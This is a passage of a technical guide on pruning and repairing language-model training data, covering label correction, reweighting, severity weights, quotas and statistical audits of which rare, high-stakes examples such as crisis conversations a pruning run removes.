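Correcting a mislabelled rare example, instead of deleting it, fixes the error without making such examples even rarer. In one HH-RLHF test pair, someone who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The annotator preferred a reply that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that recommends a bus or a taxi. If a pair like this were in the training data, deleting it would lose a high-stakes example, but reversing the label would make it useful.

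Repair also works on exempted examples. Song and colleagues reversed the labels of 34 of the 39 exempted errors in the repaired dataset. For the other five, Gemini had found neither label in the comparison correct, so there was no obvious label to reverse, and they stayed in the dataset because they were exempt.

Reversing a label risks replacing a minority's judgment with the majority's. When Song and colleagues used three language models from different companies to judge the same flagged test pairs, all three verdicts matched on only 48% of them. Reversing labels is easiest to justify when the original choice is plainly dangerous, as in the drink-driving case. If people disagree about values, keeping the dissenting labels, as Oh and colleagues did with labels that contradicted a global model, is safer, as is using soft labels or jury learning.

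When the text is faulty, developers can rewrite it. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify whether a question warrants treating groups of people differently. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for a director of religious education, but an employer shouldn't consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer.

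Training raised accuracy from 39.0% to 68.2%, but it also made the model's explanations more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions. In the diocese case, the model reached the right answer but claimed that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The researchers had another language model write a safer explanation for each of these cases. They kept only rewrites that scored as less toxic and still supported the correct answer. They then trained the model further on these rewrites and the original training data. Harmful cases fell from 435 to 119, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 68.8%.

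Developers can also add new examples. This may be the only useful option when a dataset has just a handful of examples of some kind, because a quota can only keep what is already there. A few hundred can make a difference, as Bianchi and colleagues found with safety examples, but they need to differ from the existing ones. Copies of the farewell message would teach the model little about other ways people say goodbye.

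### Giving examples more weight

Developers can give a group's examples more influence on training by multiplying their loss by a weight, instead of keeping more of them. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In 99% of the pictures, the digit has its usual colour, so a model can learn to rely on colour instead of shape. The researchers compared random subsets with reweighted ones, where the unusual pictures had more weight, and balanced ones, which had equal numbers of usual and unusual pictures. When there were too few unusual pictures to fill a balanced subset, they added altered copies.

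They report that changing the balance in these ways can remove a known bias, though they describe the test as a toy example. They argue for smaller datasets but accept that pruning can remove rare examples that matter for safety.

Giving rare examples more weight in training can't bring back the ones that pruning deleted, and it magnifies errors in those that remain. If a random subset of 1,000 pictures has ten with unusual colours, each of the ten needs 99 times the weight of an ordinary picture for the two groups to have equal influence. One wrong label among the ten then counts as much as 99 wrong labels among the ordinary pictures.

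In Vysogorets and colleagues' tests, weighting worked less well than quotas. Weighting each class by its error rate raised worst-class accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 dataset by 5.7 points, while DRoP's quotas raised it by 9.5 points with half the data. Applying the weights after pruning with EL2N left about as much inequality between classes as before pruning.

The researchers also computed EL2N scores with a model trained using the weights, which produced some of the most unequal results in the study. A likely reason is that the weighted model made smaller errors on the weak classes, so their images got low EL2N scores, as if they were easy, and pruning removed more of them.

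### Sampling the examples with the highest loss

Another approach needs no group labels, because it concentrates on whichever examples the model currently does worst on. It minimises the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss among the worst share α of examples:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell \mid \ell \geq \ell_\alpha\,\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on an example and ℓ_α is the cutoff for the worst share. If eight examples have a loss of 0.1 and two others have losses of 1 and 3, the average loss is 0.48, but the conditional value at risk for the worst 20% is 2.

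Training on this directly is difficult because only about a fraction α of each random batch affects the update, which makes the updates noisy. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) instead adjusts how likely each example is to be drawn. All examples start out equally likely. After each step, the method raises the probability of the example it just used, and raises it more if the loss was high. It caps each example's probability at 1/α times the starting value.

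On three image datasets, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower conditional value at risk. It also did better than ordinary training on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes, although the difference was small for one of the two networks. The researchers suggest that this network fitted the training data so well that hardly any high losses remained.

High loss is a poor indicator of high stakes. With α at 10%, the worst share of 200,000 conversations contains 20,000, so even if it included all 400 crisis conversations, they would make up only 2% of it. In the helpline example, the mislabelled sofa message had a loss of 1.05 after the last epoch and the farewell message had 0.92, so the method would give the mislabelled message slightly more emphasis.

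### Adding a severity weight

Developers who want stakes to affect pruning have to put them into the rule. In DRoP's formula, they could multiply each error rate by a weight *c*ₖ for the harm that a mistake on class *k* would do:

$$d_k = d \cdot \frac{c_k e_k}{\overline{c e}}$$

where the denominator is the average of *c*ₖ*e*ₖ over the dataset.

Suppose a model gets 5% of the 400 crisis conversations wrong, compared with 10% of the others, and developers keep 10% of the data. Without a severity weight, DRoP keeps 20 crisis conversations, half as many as random pruning would, because the model already does well on them. With a weight of 10, meaning one mistake in a crisis counts as much as 10 ordinary mistakes, it keeps 198. With a weight of 20, it keeps 393 and drops 373 of the nearly 20,000 ordinary conversations it would otherwise have kept.

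Someone has to judge whether the weight should be 10 or 20, because they can't calculate it from the dataset. None of the studies in this section tested this formula, but two used severity weights in training.

*Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, a 2026 paper, multiplies the loss on each medical example by

$$w = \alpha\, p_{\text{nc}} + \beta\, p_{\text{n}} + \gamma\, p_{\text{c}}$$

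where the three probabilities say how likely the case is to be non-critical, neutral or critical, and α, β and γ set the importance of each category. With illustrative values of 0.5, 1 and 3, a case with a 70% chance of being critical and a 20% chance of being neutral gets a weight of 2.35. Using probabilities means that an uncertain case still gets some extra weight.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of severity weights in the *DART* experiment. A language model rated each harmful explanation as mild, moderate, severe or extreme, and the researchers repeated its rewritten version one, two, three or four times in the training data, respectively. The table shows how many harmful cases remained. The model had rated no cases as extreme.

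| | Severe | Moderate | Mild | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before repair | 283 | 121 | 31 | 435 |
| After repair, equal weights | 102 | 39 | 10 | 151 |
| After repair, severity weights | 71 | 34 | 14 | 119 |

The weights left 31 fewer severe cases but four more mild ones. They helped only when the ratings were mostly right. When the researchers assigned random ratings to 40% of the cases, 146 cases remained, almost as many as with equal weights. According to the paper, the researchers found the harmful cases on the test questions and then trained on rewritten answers to them. The table therefore shows how the weights divided the repair among known cases, but gives little evidence about new ones.

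Developers can also use examples instead of numbers to show which dangers matter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes SEAL, a method that learns which fine-tuning data to select by minimising the loss on a separate set of safe examples. The dangers that SEAL takes into account therefore depend on what is in that set. If it contains only refusals of harmful requests, nothing in the method directly favours keeping conversations with people in crisis.

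### Missing labels, protected errors and unforeseen cases

Quotas require developers to know which group each example belongs to, but Dharmasiri and colleagues note that group labels are frequently unavailable, ambiguous or expensive. Finding rare examples by reading conversations at random is slow. If 400 in 200,000 conversations involve a crisis, a reviewer has to read 500 on average to find one.

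Embeddings don't reliably solve this problem. In the same study, the researchers ranked examples by how far their embeddings were from the centre of their class, to see whether this would find the exceptions to a spurious pattern. On CivilComments, the average precision was 37.3%, slightly worse than the 38.2% expected from a random ranking. Fine-tuning the embeddings raised it to only 45.8%.

A rough classifier may still be good enough to protect examples, because wrongly protecting an ordinary conversation takes up only one place in the dataset. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the 400 crisis conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Developers would then protect 2,356 conversations, including 360 that involve a crisis. These would fill about 12% of the dataset if developers keep 20,000 conversations in total, and there would be few enough for people to review. The 40 missed conversations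 would probably include the subtle ones, such as the farewell message.

A second objection is that protecting a set of examples also protects any errors in it. This matters most for small groups. The *DataRx* experiments with BeaverTails also showed that unreliable safety data can do serious damage. But developers can exempt an example from automatic deletion and still check it. An expert who spent five minutes on each of the 400 crisis conversations could read them all in about 33 hours and correct the bad ones.

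Cases that nobody thought to list are the hardest to protect. A team that sets quotas for self-harm, overdoses and violence reserves no places for reports of gas leaks. The One-of-a-Kind exemption can help because it needs no list, but it covers only isolated prompts.

Developers could also fill some places at random from the whole dataset, so that every kind of example has a chance of being kept. If they fill 5,000 of the 20,000 places this way, they can expect to keep about ten of any 400 similar conversations, even if nobody foresaw that kind. For a kind with only 40 examples, they can expect to keep one, with about a 36% chance that the random selection includes none.

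## How to check what a pruning run removed

Quotas and exemptions can fail without anyone noticing, so developers should check every pruning run, including those designed to protect rare examples. The check has six steps:

1. Before pruning, list the groups and high-stakes categories to check, and save a copy of the full dataset.
2. Label a sample of examples from each.
3. After pruning, compute each group's retention rate and retention ratio.
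4. Read a random sample of the removed examples.
5. Train one model on the pruned set and another on a random subset of the same size.
6. Test both models on the rare cases.

Only the last two steps require training.

### Choosing the groups and labelling a sample

Developers should choose the groups before looking at the results, because anyone who searches the results for gaps is likely to find some by chance. Even if pruning treats 20 groups no differently from the rest, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent 95% confidence intervals will show a gap. In their filter audit, Stranisci and colleagues used a statistical correction that limits the share of false alarms among the gaps they reported. They also drew conclusions only about the ten of 17 world regions that had at least 50 sentences.

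For minority preferences, the unit to count is a single annotator's judgment. Suppose a filter keeps all 80 majority judgments on the question about ageing parents but only four of the 20 minority ones. The minority's retention rate is 20% and its retention ratio is 0.24, even though the filter kept 84% of all judgments, which looks like light pruning.

Developers can find crisis conversations with a rough classifier, as described earlier, and have people label them, ideally without telling the labelers which ones the run removed. The resulting retention rate covers only the conversations the classifier found. If it finds 360 of the 400 crisis conversations and 126 of those survive, their retention rate is 35%. The true rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 31.5% to 41.5%, depending on how many of the 40 it missed survived.

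### Identifying groups without labels

Developers rarely know who wrote a text, but they can use what authors say about themselves. Lucy and colleagues trained a model to find statements such as "I am a designer", because a word search would also pick up other people mentioned on the page, such as customers. They found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages and a country for 63% of all sites, and estimated that the country was right for 91% of the sites they labelled. This kind of audit misses authors who don't describe themselves, and pruning may treat their writing differently.

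Word lists take less work, but they match words regardless of the situation. A list containing "suicide" and "overdose" would miss the farewell message about the cat and include news reports. A word list can also exaggerate a gap if the pruning filter reacts to the same words, because the audit then covers mainly the examples most likely to be pruned.

A third option is to guess an attribute from names, pictures or writing style. Stranisci and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and country of birth of people named in the text. This works only for people with an entry, and it could mix up people who share a name. Lucy and colleagues warn that their classifier for telling individuals from organisations probably mishandles some non-binary people because it counts common pronouns.

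When a group is small, even a fairly accurate guess at which examples belong to it can hide a large loss. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a dataset, and a classifier recognises 95% of its members but also wrongly includes 5% of everyone else. Only 28% of the examples it assigns to the group belong there. If pruning keeps half the dataset but only a quarter of the group, the true retention ratio is 0.5, but the measured ratio is 0.87. Classification errors can also create or enlarge a measured gap, for example when a dialect detector mislabels lists of search terms as dialect and a quality filter rightly removes them.

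### Computing retention rates and intervals

Suppose a run keeps 100,000 of 200,000 examples, including 140 of the 400 crisis conversations and eight of 20 reports of gas leaks:

| Group | Before | Kept | Retention rate | 95% interval | Retention ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole dataset | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50% | | 1.00 |
| Crisis conversations | 400 | 140 | 35% | 30.5–39.8% | 0.70 |
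| Gas leak reports | 20 | 8 | 40% | 21.9–61.3% | 0.80 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. For an observed rate *p̂* among *n* examples,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Dividing the ends by the dataset's rate of 50% gives an interval for the ratio, which is 0.61 to 0.80 for the crisis conversations and 0.44 to 1.23 for the gas leak reports. The run clearly removed more than its share of crisis conversations. It may have removed more or less than its share of gas leak reports, and eight out of 20 can't settle which. If the rate stayed at 40%, it would take about 100 reports before the interval excluded 50%.

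The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), is unreliable for small groups. If none of the 20 reports survived, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly, while Wilson's formula would give 0% to 16%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested both on simulated data. With 100 observations, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer observations they contained it even less often. Wilson's formula did well even on small samples.

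If the 400 conversations are the full set, 35% is their exact retention rate, and the interval shows how far that rate could differ by chance from the rate the rule would produce on similar conversations. Both formulas assume that the examples are independent. Forty accident reports written on the same form may well be kept or removed together, so they give developers less information than 40 unrelated reports would.

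### Totals that hide who was lost

An audit's result also depends on what developers count. In research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, a common pruning rule deletes users with few recorded interactions. In *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) measured what such rules remove from five datasets. The table shows how keeping only users with at least five interactions affects data from Yelp, a site where people review businesses.

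| What is counted | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Businesses | 163,998 | 143,934 | 88% |
| Interactions | 3,000,000 | 1,730,318 | 58% |
| Users | 949,214 | 129,820 | 14% |

The rule removed 86% of the users but kept 58% of the interactions, because the deleted users had about 1.5 interactions each, compared with 13 for those who remained. Someone who checked only the businesses would have seen hardly any loss. The 86% is partly due to the study's design, since Winter had already dropped ratings below 4 and randomly sampled 3 million of the remaining interactions, which shortened people's histories. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing app, the same rule removed 25% of users and 2% of interactions, so you can't tell from the threshold alone how many people a rule will exclude.

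The same could happen with preference data. If a few annotators supply most of the ratings, dropping everyone with fewer than 50 ratings could remove most of the annotators while keeping most of the ratings. An audit should therefore count authors and annotators as well as examples.

Overall measures of coverage can also miss the loss of a small group. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) group examples into clusters by their embeddings and compare each cluster's share of the full dataset with its share of the kept set. They summarise the differences as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares match and 0.69 when the two sets have no clusters in common. Across their experiments, models trained on subsets with a lower divergence tended to be more accurate. But if the 400 crisis conversations formed their own cluster and pruning deleted all of them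 while leaving the other clusters' relative sizes unchanged, the divergence would be only 0.0007.

### Reading what the run removed

Retention rates cover only the categories that developers thought to list. Reading a random sample of the removed examples can reveal other categories and show why the rule removed those examples. Mixing in some kept examples, without telling reviewers which is which, helps keep them from assuming that every removed example is bad.

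A random sample can still miss rare losses. If 1,000 of the 100,000 removed examples were high-stakes, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Developers should also have people read the losses they already know about, such as the 260 deleted crisis conversations, and count how many were duplicates, had bad replies, or were good examples that the dataset needed.

### Training on a random subset of the same size

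Pruning changes both the amount of training data and its mix. Comparing a model trained on the pruned set with one trained on a random subset of the same size isolates the effect of the mix. Without that comparison, a bad result might come only from having less data, as with the version of the toxicity ratings that kept only unanimous items.

The comparison also shows whether the pruning rule is worth using. Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions and found that random selection often matched or beat selection by five difficulty scores. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many selection methods did worse than random when choosing large datasets from pools of millions of examples. If a rule deletes crisis conversations and doesn't beat random selection on ordinary tasks, developers have little reason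 to use it.

One training run of each kind isn't enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Greek reasoning model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some initial weights and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. They calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. Other measures varied much less, and all three models reasoned in Greek as intended. Because the variation depends on the measure, developers need to check how much scores vary on their own test of rare cases. They should also draw more than one random subset, since a random half of the dataset will usually contain between 180 and 220 of the 400 crisis conversations.

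Pruning can leave a low retention ratio without harming the model. The deleted conversations may have been redundant or badly labelled, or the 140 left may be enough. In Pandia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy mostly levelled off by the time models had half the data. Even with a ratio of 1, pruning may still cause harm if too few crisis conversations remain.

If the model trained on the pruned set does worse on crises than the one trained on the random subset, the missing crisis conversations may not be the cause, because the two sets differ in many other ways. To test this, developers can train a third model on the pruned set after replacing 60 of its ordinary conversations with 60 of the deleted crisis conversations. This gives the set 200 crisis conversations, about as many as the random subset has. If the third model does better on crises than the one trained on the original pruned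 set, the missing conversations were probably responsible.

### Testing the models on rare cases

The test cases must come from unpruned data. If developers prune the test set by the same rule, they remove the cases they most need to check. In Winter's study, several older recommender algorithms scored higher when both training and test data were pruned, but this advantage largely disappeared on unpruned test data. For high-stakes requests, the test also needs harmless requests that resemble them, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

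A small test often can't show whether one model is worse than another. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, one version of a system failed a basic safety check in six of 72 cases and another in one of 72. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7, so it could be due to chance. Developers would need roughly 430 independent cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 10%.

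Zero failures can be even easier to misread. If a model fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent, it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. A model with no failures in 300 trials could still fail about 1% of the time. About 700,000 people a week may show signs of psychosis or mania in their ChatGPT conversations, and a 1% failure rate would affect about 7,000 of them.

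Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 test cases are about overdoses and the model fails none of them, its failure rate on overdoses could still plausibly be as high as about 10%.

A test with no failures is especially weak evidence that pruning has made no difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers whether a benchmark of 520 prompts can distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A model with the 0.1% rate would show no failures 59% of the time, and a model with the 0.05% rate 77% of the time, so a result with no failures would hardly show whether pruning had doubled the rate.

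These calculations also assume that each trial tests a new case. Asking ten questions 30 times each gives 300 replies but covers only ten situations. Asking each question only once or twice, however, can miss occasional failures. Even with three attempts, a model that gives a dangerous reply to a particular question 10% of the time will pass all three 73% of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt and model combinations had no failures in three attempts, which were too few to distinguish reliable behaviour from occasional failure.

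Researchers are developing ways to measure very rare failures with less testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad reply, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reverses the changes that safety fine-tuning made to a model's word probabilities, and goes further in that direction until failures are common enough to count. It then uses those counts to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

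In one test, 2,000 attempts per model typically produced no failures before or after fine-tuning. Confirming by direct counting that fine-tuning had helped took a few hundred thousand attempts in total. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, the estimation method could estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to tell a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to show that pruning has doubled a failure rate.
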